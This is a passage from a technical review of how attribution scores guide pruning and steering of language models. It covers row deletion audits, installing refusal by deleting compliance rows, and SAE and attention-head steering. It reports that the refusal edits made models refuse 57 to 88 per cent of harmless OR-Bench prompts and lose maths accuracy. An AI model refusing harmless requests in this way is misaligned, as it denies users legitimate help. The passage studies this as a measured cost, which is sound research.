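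| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2 |

Rank stability is a common check on a selector and easy to compute, but here it is badly misleading. Mean activation gives nearly the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, yet deleting the rows it ranks lowest destroys the model. A row that is active on one text tends to be active on others, so the ranking is reproducible whether or not later layers use the row's output. Wanda did worse with more text, with perplexity rising from 196,927 with 8 samples to 360,083 with 128. Instability isn't a good sign either, since integrated gradients is more stable than LRP and also better at finding spare rows, both here and on Qwen3-8B.

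The perplexities for top deletion are much less informative than their size suggests. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Anything higher is worse than uniform guessing, and differences above that level reflect only how confidently the damaged model predicts wrong tokens. LRP's validity gap is by far the largest in the table, but that is therefore no reason to prefer it to integrated gradients.

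Deleting the top-ranked rows does not distinguish between the selectors even at 5 per cent, where perplexity reaches 611,000 for LRP, 653,000 for integrated gradients and 715,000 for mean activation. Mean activation can evidently find rows the model needs. It is weaker at the bottom of the ranking, because a row with low activity is not necessarily safe to delete.

### Deletion rates that leave a working model

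Nobody would use a language model with a perplexity of 98, let alone 830. LRP's accuracy at 30 per cent deletion is no better than that of random choice, even though its perplexity is about 900 times lower. Smaller deletions are closer to what an engineer would do. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after deleting the lowest-ranked 10 per cent of rows:

| Model | Intact | Random | Wanda, by row | Mean activation | LRP | Integrated gradients | Consensus |
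|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.3 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 27.8 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.4 | 29.8 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 31.6 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.2 | 37.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 64.5 |

Integrated gradients does well on every model. LRP is barely better than random choice on Llama-3.1-8B, the model Eswar and colleagues use for most of their further checks.

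The general result reverses on Gemma-3-12B. Deleting the rows that Wanda and mean activation ranked lowest made no measurable difference to accuracy or perplexity, while deleting those ranked lowest by each of the three attribution methods did some damage. The baselines had lost this lead by 15 per cent deletion, where perplexity was 15,100 for Wanda and 680 for mean activation, against 69 for integrated gradients. But an engineer who wants a working model would stop deleting before that point.

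### Choosing rows or choosing layers

As the shuffling tests on networks pruned before training showed, a ranking can succeed merely by taking the right number of parts from each layer. That could happen here too, because each selector ranks all the model's rows in one list. In an appendix, Eswar and colleagues report matched random controls, which keep the layer counts of LRP or integrated gradients but choose the rows at random. The perplexities after deleting 30 per cent are:

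| Rows deleted | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random, anywhere | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| Random, with LRP's layer counts | 459 | 649 |
| LRP's own rows | 830 | 724 |
| Random, with integrated gradients' layer counts | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Integrated gradients' own rows | 98 | 229 |

Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the consensus ranking, which reached 66 on Llama, and correctly conclude that layer counts alone do not explain the consensus ranking's success. But when each method is compared with its own control, LRP's choice of rows within layers was no better than chance on either model. It may have been worse than chance on Llama, but perplexities after random deletion on Llama-3.2-1B varied by about a third of their mean across three seeds, so the difference between 459 and 830 is weak evidence.

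Integrated gradients chooses rows well, but about 71 per cent of its improvement over random deletion on Llama and 74 per cent on Qwen, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from how many rows it deletes in each layer. Attribution methods place most of the importance in early and middle layers. Weight magnitude and Wanda score late layers higher, so ranking rows globally by either one deletes more from the early layers, apparently with terrible results.

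This makes the audit a harsh test of Wanda. The original Wanda removes the same share of weights from every row, so the scale of one matrix never competes with that of another. In their 2025 work on language models, Hatefi and colleagues ranked individual weights by LRP under that rule and deleted half of them. These are the resulting perplexities:

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
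| TinyLlama | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

With the layer shares fixed, LRP's large advantage disappears, and Wanda is ahead on average task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. With 8,192 text samples instead of 128, LRP's perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, slightly better than Wanda's. When Hatefi and colleagues searched a small model, OPT-125M, for the weights that perform the Mary-and-John task, Wanda did best when weights were ranked within rows, and LRP did best when they were ranked together across layers. Although the two studies delete different units, LRP seems most useful in both for deciding how much to remove from each layer.

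Eswar and colleagues also suggest that the rows on which LRP and integrated gradients disagree carry a stronger signal than the rows on which they agree. They found that deleting the rows chosen only by LRP gave a perplexity of 28 on Llama, against 66 for the consensus. But the two lists share about half of their combined rows, so the rows chosen only by LRP should make up roughly 10 per cent of the model, not 30. Deleting 10 per cent by the consensus ranking gives a perplexity of 16, which is lower than LRP's 28.

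### Installing refusal by deletion

For the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four chat models refuse more harmful requests. They measured a refusal margin $m(x)$ at the last position of the prompt. This margin is the average logit of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average logit of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The attribution method gives each row a signed contribution to the margin, and rows with negative contributions push the model towards compliance.

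Harmful and benign prompts have much in common, and many rows will push towards compliance on both. The method therefore averages each row's push separately over 64 harmful prompts and 64 matched benign ones, converts the averages to percentile ranks within each layer, and subtracts:

$$S_i=\hat I_i^{\text{harmful}}-\hat I_i^{\text{benign}}-\lambda\,\hat I_i^{\text{language}}$$

The last term protects rows that matter for predicting ordinary text from deletion. Deleting the fraction $k$ of rows with the highest $S_i$ should remove the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests and leave most of its other abilities intact.

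For each kind of harm, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and $k$. Among the combinations where the model refused no more than 10 per cent of benign prompts and kept its perplexity below 100, they report the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts. Reporting the best result somewhat inflates the refusal rates, though neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points of it.

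On Llama-3.1-8B, deleting rows chosen by the attribution methods made the model refuse 82 to 95 per cent of requests involving hate and crime, and at most 8 per cent of benign prompts. Deleting rows chosen by mean activation had the opposite effect, cutting the refusal rate for hateful requests from 48.8 to 12.4 per cent.

For each kind of harm, Eswar and colleagues also compared the rows selected by LRP with three matched random draws. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

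| Harm | Rows deleted (%) | LRP's rows | Random, average | Random, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 81.4 | 27.4 | 38.6 |
| Crime | 2 | 92.6 | 26.4 | 36.0 |
| Adult content | 1 | 49.8 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Medical | 10 | 76.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Legal | 10 | 56.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

LRP's choice of rows within layers clearly matters here, although it did not in the general test. If the domains were independent and LRP's rows were no better than random ones, they would come first of four in all five domains about once in a thousand tries. The domains are not fully independent, but the margins are also very large. One likely reason for the better result is that the refusal score ranks rows within each layer before comparing them, so it depends less on differences between layers.

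The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because random deletion itself lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests from 48.8 to 27.4 per cent. That drop accounts for part of the 54-point gap, and LRP raised the original rate by about 33 percentage points. The random rows were also chosen without $\lambda$, which protects ordinary language. In a separate run, deleting 2 per cent of rows at random raised perplexity to 32, compared with 13 for LRP deletions of the same size for hate and crime. The medical and legal controls may be close to zero because the model could no longer write a coherent refusal. Drawing the random rows from those that matter as little to language as LRP's would separate damage to language from the effect of LRP's selection.

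Eswar and colleagues ran this control only for LRP and only on Llama-3.1-8B. They treat results on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, as evidence that the edited models had learned more than the opening words of a refusal. The attribution methods reached 76 to 98 per cent on its hate and crime categories. But the random selector reached 78 per cent on hate and 84 per cent on crime, where integrated gradients reached 76. The SorryBench results therefore don't clearly support the claim that the choice of rows matters.

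### The costs of the edits

The edited models refused many more harmless requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, and the unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused about 30 per cent of them. Deleting the neurons selected by the attribution methods raised this to between 57 and 88 per cent. Eswar and colleagues had imposed a limit on benign refusals, but it did not prevent the increase, presumably because its benign prompts were easier to recognise as harmless.

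The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, by 22 to 34 percentage points from 51 per cent. Random deletion at its own best settings lowered it by 43 to 50 points, so the attribution methods did less damage.

LRP's medical and legal edits deleted 10 per cent of the rows and left the model unable to solve any of the GSM8K problems. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, fell from 68 to about 23 per cent, no better than guessing. The medical edit therefore left the model unusable, although its result of 76.8 per cent against 0.3 looks like the strongest evidence of specificity in the table. Integrated gradients deleted only 1 per cent of rows and reached a lower refusal rate on medical requests, 57.6 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell by 9 points.

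Neither attribution method was best on every model. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, and the two methods performed equally well on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. An engineer would have to test both on the model in question.

### Two lists with almost nothing in common

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but their lists of the top 1 per cent of rows barely overlap. Of the rows on at least one list, 3 to 6 per cent are on both, compared with about 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace, where many different sets of rows are enough to install it.

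"Redundant" could mislead here, because deleting either set changed the behaviour in the audit. When two units back each other up, as in the earlier example with $\min(1,a+b)$, deleting one changes nothing. A sum of many small effects fits the audit better. Suppose ten rows each push towards compliance with a strength of 1, and the rest of the model pushes towards refusal with a strength of 7. The model complies, because 10 is greater than 7. Deleting any four of the ten rows leaves 6 against 7, and the model refuses. There are 210 such sets of four, and many pairs of them have no rows in common. Four rows drawn at random from a million would almost never be four of these ten, so a matched random control would almost always leave the model complying.

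In this example, LRP and integrated gradients could each find some of the rows that matter and miss the others. The successful edit would confirm that the selected rows push towards compliance, but not that the list is complete or that any one row on it is special.

The two methods may also have cut the same process at different depths. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), which removes toxic behaviour by deleting connections, distinguishes a path along a circuit, which is enough to carry the behaviour, from a cut through it, which stops the behaviour. The same flow can be cut at several depths. On Llama-3.1-8B, in the hate domain, 44 per cent of LRP's top rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40 per cent of integrated gradients' top rows were in the first third.

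Eswar and colleagues do not claim that the selected rows are necessary for installing refusal, and they did not test this. Their results suggest that LRP's rows are not necessary, since integrated gradients achieved a similar effect while leaving most of LRP's rows in place. The deleted rows were also chosen for promoting compliance. Refusal comes from what remains after the deletion, and the experiment does not locate the rows that produce it.

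The distinction matters for claims about shared mechanisms. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) deletes the weights with the most influence on harmful answers, except those important for benign tasks, and concludes that different harms share one mechanism. On Qwen3-8B, Eswar and colleagues found that the rows LRP selected overlapped substantially for hate and crime (0.445) and for medical and legal requests (0.287), but by at most 0.13 across the two groups. If LRP and integrated gradients can select nearly separate rows for the same harm, however, low overlap between different harms is weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

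### Deleting toxicity and repetition

Hatefi and colleagues used a similar contrast to remove bad habits from OPT-125M. For each component they subtract its average relevance on the bad examples from its average relevance on general text,

$$\bar R_i^{\text{diff}}=\bar R_i^{\text{general}}-\bar R_i^{\text{undesired}}$$

and delete the components with the lowest values. For toxicity, the bad examples were 93 prompts to which the model gave answers scoring at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic toxicity scale. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of those in the first layer of the MLP blocks, lowered the average toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. For repetition, they used 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself and deleted about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03 per cent. The answers became more varied. LRP worked better than Wanda or the gradient in both cases.

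The small side effects are encouraging, but this experiment is weaker evidence about the attribution than the refusal audit is. Hatefi and colleagues measured the improvement on the same prompts they had used to select the neurons, and they had picked those prompts because the original answers were extremely toxic. Almost any change to the model will alter some answers, and answers that start near the top of the toxicity scale are more likely to fall than rise. Deleting 100 random neurons would show how much toxicity falls for this reason alone, but they compared LRP only with other scoring methods. LRP did better than those methods, which is some evidence that its choice of neurons mattered.

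### Parts that look removable only together

Deleting all the low-ranked components at once can make important ones look dispensable. Suppose a model's output is $s+a-b$, with $s=1$ and $a=b=5$. Deleting both $a$ and $b$ leaves the output at 1, so a pruned model containing only $s$ matches the original. Yet deleting only $b$ raises the output to 6, and deleting only $a$ lowers it to −4. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other, which suggests that real transformers may contain such pairs.

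Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter standard, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. If a set of components is important for an output, every larger set that includes it must also reproduce that output. In the example, the set containing only $s$ fails, because $s$ and $a$ together give 6. With 20 supposedly unimportant components there are over a million combinations to check, and partial deletions add more. An earlier version of their method sampled combinations at random. The new version searches for the combinations that do the most damage, and trains a decomposition of the model's weights to reproduce the output despite them. They applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

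A ranking can also discard parts that only work together with others. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that when attribution patching kept only a small part of the model on the Mary-and-John task, it removed the S-inhibition heads, which help the model avoid repeating the name that appears twice. They therefore use attribution patching only to narrow the search, then choose among the remaining parts with a slower, trained pruning method.

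In the refusal audit, a smaller deletion did more harm than a larger one. On Llama-3.2-3B, deleting the lowest 15 per cent of rows in the consensus ranking raised perplexity from 13 to 323, while deleting the lowest 25 per cent, which includes all of those rows, raised it to only 75. Testing only the larger deletion would have made the rows look much safer than they are. Eswar and colleagues tested 18 deletion rates for each ranking, each adding rows to the previous set, so there could well be more damaging combinations among the rows that a selector marks as safe.

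## Steering experiments: attribution scores as a guide to what to steer

A pruning score has to predict what a model loses when a component is set to zero, whereas a steering score has to predict how the model's behaviour changes, and in which direction, when someone raises the component's activation, often far beyond its usual range. Engineers often choose what to steer without measuring either effect. For example, to make a model talk about apples, they look for an SAE feature that is strongly active on text about apples and turn it up.

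### Features that respond to a word and features that produce it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that this procedure often picks features that steer badly. They distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which change the text it writes, and score every feature for each role.

Both scores use a list $L$ of 20 tokens. Arad and colleagues multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, much as in direct logit attribution, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest values. These are the tokens the feature would promote if its direction reached the output unchanged. They then collect between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active, and take from each sentence the token where its activation peaks. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of them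 on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then look at whichever token from $L$ the model now ranks highest. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

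$$S_{\text{out}}=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p\;\Big|_{\text{steered}}-\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p\;\Big|_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The bracketed term is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the score is roughly the increase in the probability that the model's next token comes from the top of the list.

One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The tokens it promotes are forms of the word "hair", and steering with it turned "She saw" into a sentence about a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess". The input score of 0 means only that the tokens on which the feature is most active are different from those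 it promotes.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in the layers between mostly scored low on both. Very few features scored high on both.

They then steered with each feature and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in each generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did no better than the full set. Some of the gain comes from choosing late layers, where the average was already about 0.8, but filtering by output score within those layers still raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4.

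This test shows that a single forward pass per feature can predict much of what happens over 20 tokens of generated text. However, the test favours the output score, because both the score and the measure of success depend on the same 20 tokens. The output score is also measured by intervening on the model, as in activation patching, so its success does not show that an attribution calculated on the unmodified model would have found the same features.

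### The dispute over AxBench

In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, an independent language model gives each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. On this benchmark, SAEs steered worse than simple baselines such as the difference between average activations. Arad and colleagues suspected that poor choice of features was partly to blame, and repeated the test on two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA, in the table, fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

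| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, AxBench's run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but that figure compares their filtered features with AxBench's run. Against their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. Each feature in AxBench comes with one concept, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test, and a user who needs that concept still has no good way to steer. The scores for LoRA and prompting, however, cover all the concepts, easy and hard.

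In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features mainly by what activates them and still got good results. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users label their posts with tags such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity across a post predicted the tag. They discarded features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each website. On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several websites steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, which is well above the difference of average activations but below prompting.

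Some of this improvement comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the tags than with AxBench's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature. But the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels. This remained true without the output score, though performance dropped modestly.

That result is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that input activations are poor predictors of which features steer well. The findings may differ because the output score covers only the next token after "In my experience,", whereas some features influence the text later. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a layer 17 feature labelled "Alcohol" and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. A test of the next token could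 easily miss such a feature. The two selectors also measure activity differently, and a feature that stays active throughout posts about baseball may represent the topic rather than a particular word. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method, so the result may depend on the model or its SAEs.

### Attributions compared with measured steering effects

Neither of these selectors is strictly an attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions directly in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They scored SAE features with several methods, steered with each feature and compared the results. They used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and an SAE that divides its layer 7 activations into 32,768 features.

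They first trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the SAE features at the last token. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input to score each feature by its contribution to the probe's output. To test steering, they raised each of 116 commonly active features at the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

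On the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but much less with the measured effects. In the table, "size" compares the scores and effects without their signs, and "direction" includes the signs. An asterisk marks a correlation that is still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

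| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three methods share a row for the linear probe because they give it identical scores. The size correlations are weak. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correction. Twenty features are too few to detect a modest correlation reliably, so this is not strong evidence that the effect is absent.

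The failure on direction seems to come largely from the way they averaged the scores. For the linear probe, the average attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ the feature's average activation over 2,000 test sentences, and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance. Suppose that $w_j=2$ and the feature's average over the test sentences is 0.50. If the background sample happens to average 0.45, the attribution is +0.10. If it averages 0.55, the attribution is −0.10. The sign is close to a coin flip even if the probe is perfect, whereas the weight $w_j$ keeps its sign whichever sentences the researcher draws.

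The attributions for single sentences support this reading. If a feature is active in a sentence, its activation there is usually above the background average, so the attribution has the same sign as $w_j$. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these local scores with the averaged ones on features active in each sentence, measuring the effect of deleting the feature. For the linear probe, the local scores had a direction correlation of 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. The local scores were no better at predicting the size of the effect once inactive features were left out. Averaging signed attributions against a background drawn from the same data is therefore a poor way to decide which way to push a feature.

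Another limitation is that the attributions explain the probe, while the steering effects concern GPT-2's own predictions. A feature may help the probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The weak correlations could come from attributions that explain the probe poorly or from a difference between the probe and the model, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also covers only one small model, one layer and one pair of words, so it provides little evidence about attributions calculated directly on a large model's output.

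### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They then measured how well the attributions identified the features whose activations had changed, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen changed feature above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

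For inserted words, SHAP scored 0.792 and the probe weights 0.610. For deleted words, they scored 0.520 and 0.503, barely better than guessing. But GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect.

The position of the edit may also matter. The SAE features were read at the last token, and the inserted word was always next to it, at the end of the sentence, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. Appending a clause and then removing it would keep the position fixed and show whether deletion itself is the problem. Until somebody does this, the result is a reason for caution when using attributions to find what a prompt lacks, but not evidence of a general asymmetry.

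### Why a wrong sign does more harm than a wrong size

Suppose an engineer pushes component $i$ by an amount $u_i$, and each unit of push changes the behaviour by $e_i$. For small pushes, the total change is approximately

$$\Delta F\approx\sum_i u_i e_i$$

If every push has the right sign, every term is positive, no matter how badly the engineer misjudges the sizes. With ten components that should each contribute 1, the right sizes give a total of 10. If each push is too weak or too strong by up to a factor of two, the total is between 5 and 20, and the engineer can bring it back to 10 by adjusting the overall strength.

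A wrong sign makes a component work against the others. With seven of the ten signs right, the total is $7-3=4$. The engineer can reach 10 by steering 2.5 times as strongly, but every side effect grows too. With five signs right, the total is zero at any strength. If the effects are equal and a share $q$ of the signs is right, the total is $2q-1$ times its intended value.

A score that predicts the size of an effect but not its direction may be good enough for choosing what to prune, since deletion requires no choice of direction, but useless for combining many features into a steering vector. With a single feature the problem is minor, because an engineer can try both directions.

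### Choosing attention heads for long answers

An attribution calculated on the model's own output avoids the mismatch between probe and model. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, did this for behaviours that show only over a whole answer, such as writing in verse. They start with two prompts that differ in one respect, for example "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question, and collect the model's answer to each. If $x$ and $y$ are the first prompt and its answer, and $y'$ is the answer to the second prompt, the score of head $h$ is

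$$s_h=\log P(y'\mid x,\,z_h\!\leftarrow\! z'_h)-\log P(y\mid x,\,z_h\!\leftarrow\! z'_h)$$

where $z_h\leftarrow z'_h$ means replacing the head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second. The score is high if this one replacement makes the verse answer more likely relative to the prose answer. It is activation patching with a whole answer in place of a single token. They also tested attribution patching, the linear estimate of the same effect, and a knockout score, which sets the head's output to zero instead.

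They compared these three selectors with probe accuracy and random choice on three models and three tasks: making the model refuse, making it less flattering and making it write in verse. An answer counted as a success only if another language model gave it the highest grade for showing the behaviour, staying relevant and reading fluently. These are the average success rates:

| Selector | Success rate |
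|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.34 |
| Random heads | 0.27 |
| Knockout | 0.26 |

The linear estimate, which takes little compute, did as well as the experiment it approximates. The knockout score did slightly worse than random choice, which is direct evidence that a score based on deletion can be a poor guide to steering. Even without backup heads, a knockout measures only the effect of removing the head, not the effect of using it to carry the verse signal into a prose prompt.

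The averages cover 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. Some of these steer every head, which makes all the selectors equivalent, so the averages understate the differences between selectors when few heads are steered. With the best settings, the patching-based methods reached at least 80 per cent success while steering no more than 5 per cent of heads, except for refusal on one model. But the ranking varied. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered Qwen-14B towards verse by overwriting heads with their average activation on verse prompts, probes reached 0.45 and activation patching 0.20.

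How much the selector mattered also depended on the steering method. At least one of the three causal selectors significantly beat the baseline in 17 of 18 comparisons when the vector was the difference of average activations, but in only 8 of 18 when an optimiser trained the vector, as in a fitted edit. On some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a chosen few, so an engineer who cares only about the target behaviour may not need a selector.

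### Attribution methods compared by their steering results

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, hold the steering procedure fixed and change only the attribution method. Their method, GrAInS, scores input tokens by their contribution to the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a rejected one. The scores determine what the steering vector contains rather than where to apply it. For each of 50 examples, they find the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the three that most favour the rejected one. They mask each group in turn and record how the activations at the last token change in every layer. For each layer, they then calculate the main direction of these changes across the examples, separately for the two groups, and subtract one direction from the other to get the steering vector.

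The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on three tests: answering truthfully, recognising toxic text, and following the information in a given passage.

| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| At random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
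| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Random tokens account for 2.7 of the 9.7 points that integrated gradients gained on average. The remaining 7 points depend on which tokens are chosen, so the quality of the attribution matters a lot here.

The order is almost the reverse of the one in the remove-and-retrain test on images, probably because GrAInS masks the chosen tokens. Masking moves them to the baseline, and integrated gradients is designed to measure that change. The comparison covers only one model and gives a single figure for each test, so the 1.6-point gap between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients may not be reliable. The larger gaps between random tokens, the gradient and the two better methods are more convincing.

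### When important heads make bad steering targets

Amplifying a component can do harm even when the component is important to the task. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how language models close parentheses in code. A line such as `print(str(str(str(123` needs four closing parentheses, which the models they studied can write as one token. All the GPT-2 models they tested failed every time on the four-parenthesis version of the task.

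They ranked attention heads by their direct contribution to the final logits. A head ranks highly if it promotes the right number of parentheses on several versions of the task without also promoting the wrong ones. They then multiplied the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on four parentheses from 0 to about 100 per cent. Some heads already promoted the right answer, but other components outweighed them. In CodeLlama-7B, one head on its own gave the right answer almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent.

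For comparison, Rai and colleagues used activation patching to find the circuit for each version of the task and ranked heads by their average patching effect. On models with more than a billion parameters, strengthening the top circuit heads worked about as well as strengthening those with the best direct contributions. On the smaller GPT-2 models, strengthening the top circuit heads did not help with four parentheses, and strengthening more heads sometimes made performance worse.

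The two rankings were often quite different. Rai and colleagues took the smallest set of heads from their own ranking that brought a model to nearly 100 per cent, and found that between 20 and 100 per cent of those heads also appeared near the top of the circuit ranking. In CodeLlama and Llama 2, steering only the shared heads was enough. In Pythia-6.9B, steering the one shared head alone had no effect, but steering four other heads from either ranking brought the model to about 100 per cent. These two sets of four had no heads in common, so neither was necessary.

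In GPT-2 Medium, Rai and colleagues got about 100 per cent accuracy by strengthening the ten best heads. When they also strengthened five circuit heads that work at earlier positions in the text, accuracy fell to 4 per cent, and with ten such heads it was almost zero. These heads can influence the final prediction only by passing information to other heads, and the researchers suggest that amplifying them disturbs that process.

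For example, suppose one head counts the open parentheses and sends the number 2 to a second head, which then promotes the token with two closing parentheses. Doubling the second head's output strengthens the right answer, but doubling the first head's output sends the number 4, so the second head promotes the wrong token. Deleting either head would stop the model from doing the task, so both belong in a faithful account of how it does the task, but only the second is a good target for steering.

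The failure of the circuit ranking in small models therefore doesn't show that the circuit was wrong. Patching replaces a head's output with another value from the model's ordinary range, while this kind of steering makes the output larger than usual. The two rankings measure different effects, and direct logit attribution happens to match the intervention better, though it may match less well on other tasks. With heads ranked on arithmetic problems, the same method raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14 to 35 per cent but left GPT-2 XL at zero on addition.

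### Whether the top-ranked set is the best set

Most selection methods score components one at a time and then steer the top $k$ together. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this step with SAE features. Their scores compare how strongly or how often a feature is active on examples of the desired and undesired behaviour, so they are statistics rather than attributions. As they raised $k$ from 100 to 1,500, steering success improved at first and then levelled off or fell, so adding more features with positive scores did not reliably help.

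They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random draws from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. This shows that the ranking does not find the best possible set, but it is weak evidence against the ranking, because the best of 32 sets would often beat the original by chance and the replacement features also ranked near the top of a very long list.

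Their own method keeps fewer top-ranked features and adds each one's nearest neighbours, which are features that point in a similar direction. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and some of these may get low scores even though they are useful for steering. The table shows the percentage of Gemma-2-2B's answers that were successfully detoxified with each of four scores.

| Features used | Mean difference | SAIF (frequency) | STA (both) | SpARE (mutual information) |
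|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 68.57 | 66.46 | 69.10 | 70.42 |
| Fewer top-ranked, plus random ones | 66.97 | 65.63 | 64.05 | 69.06 |
| Ten times as many top-ranked | 66.21 | 64.84 | 65.79 | 69.06 |
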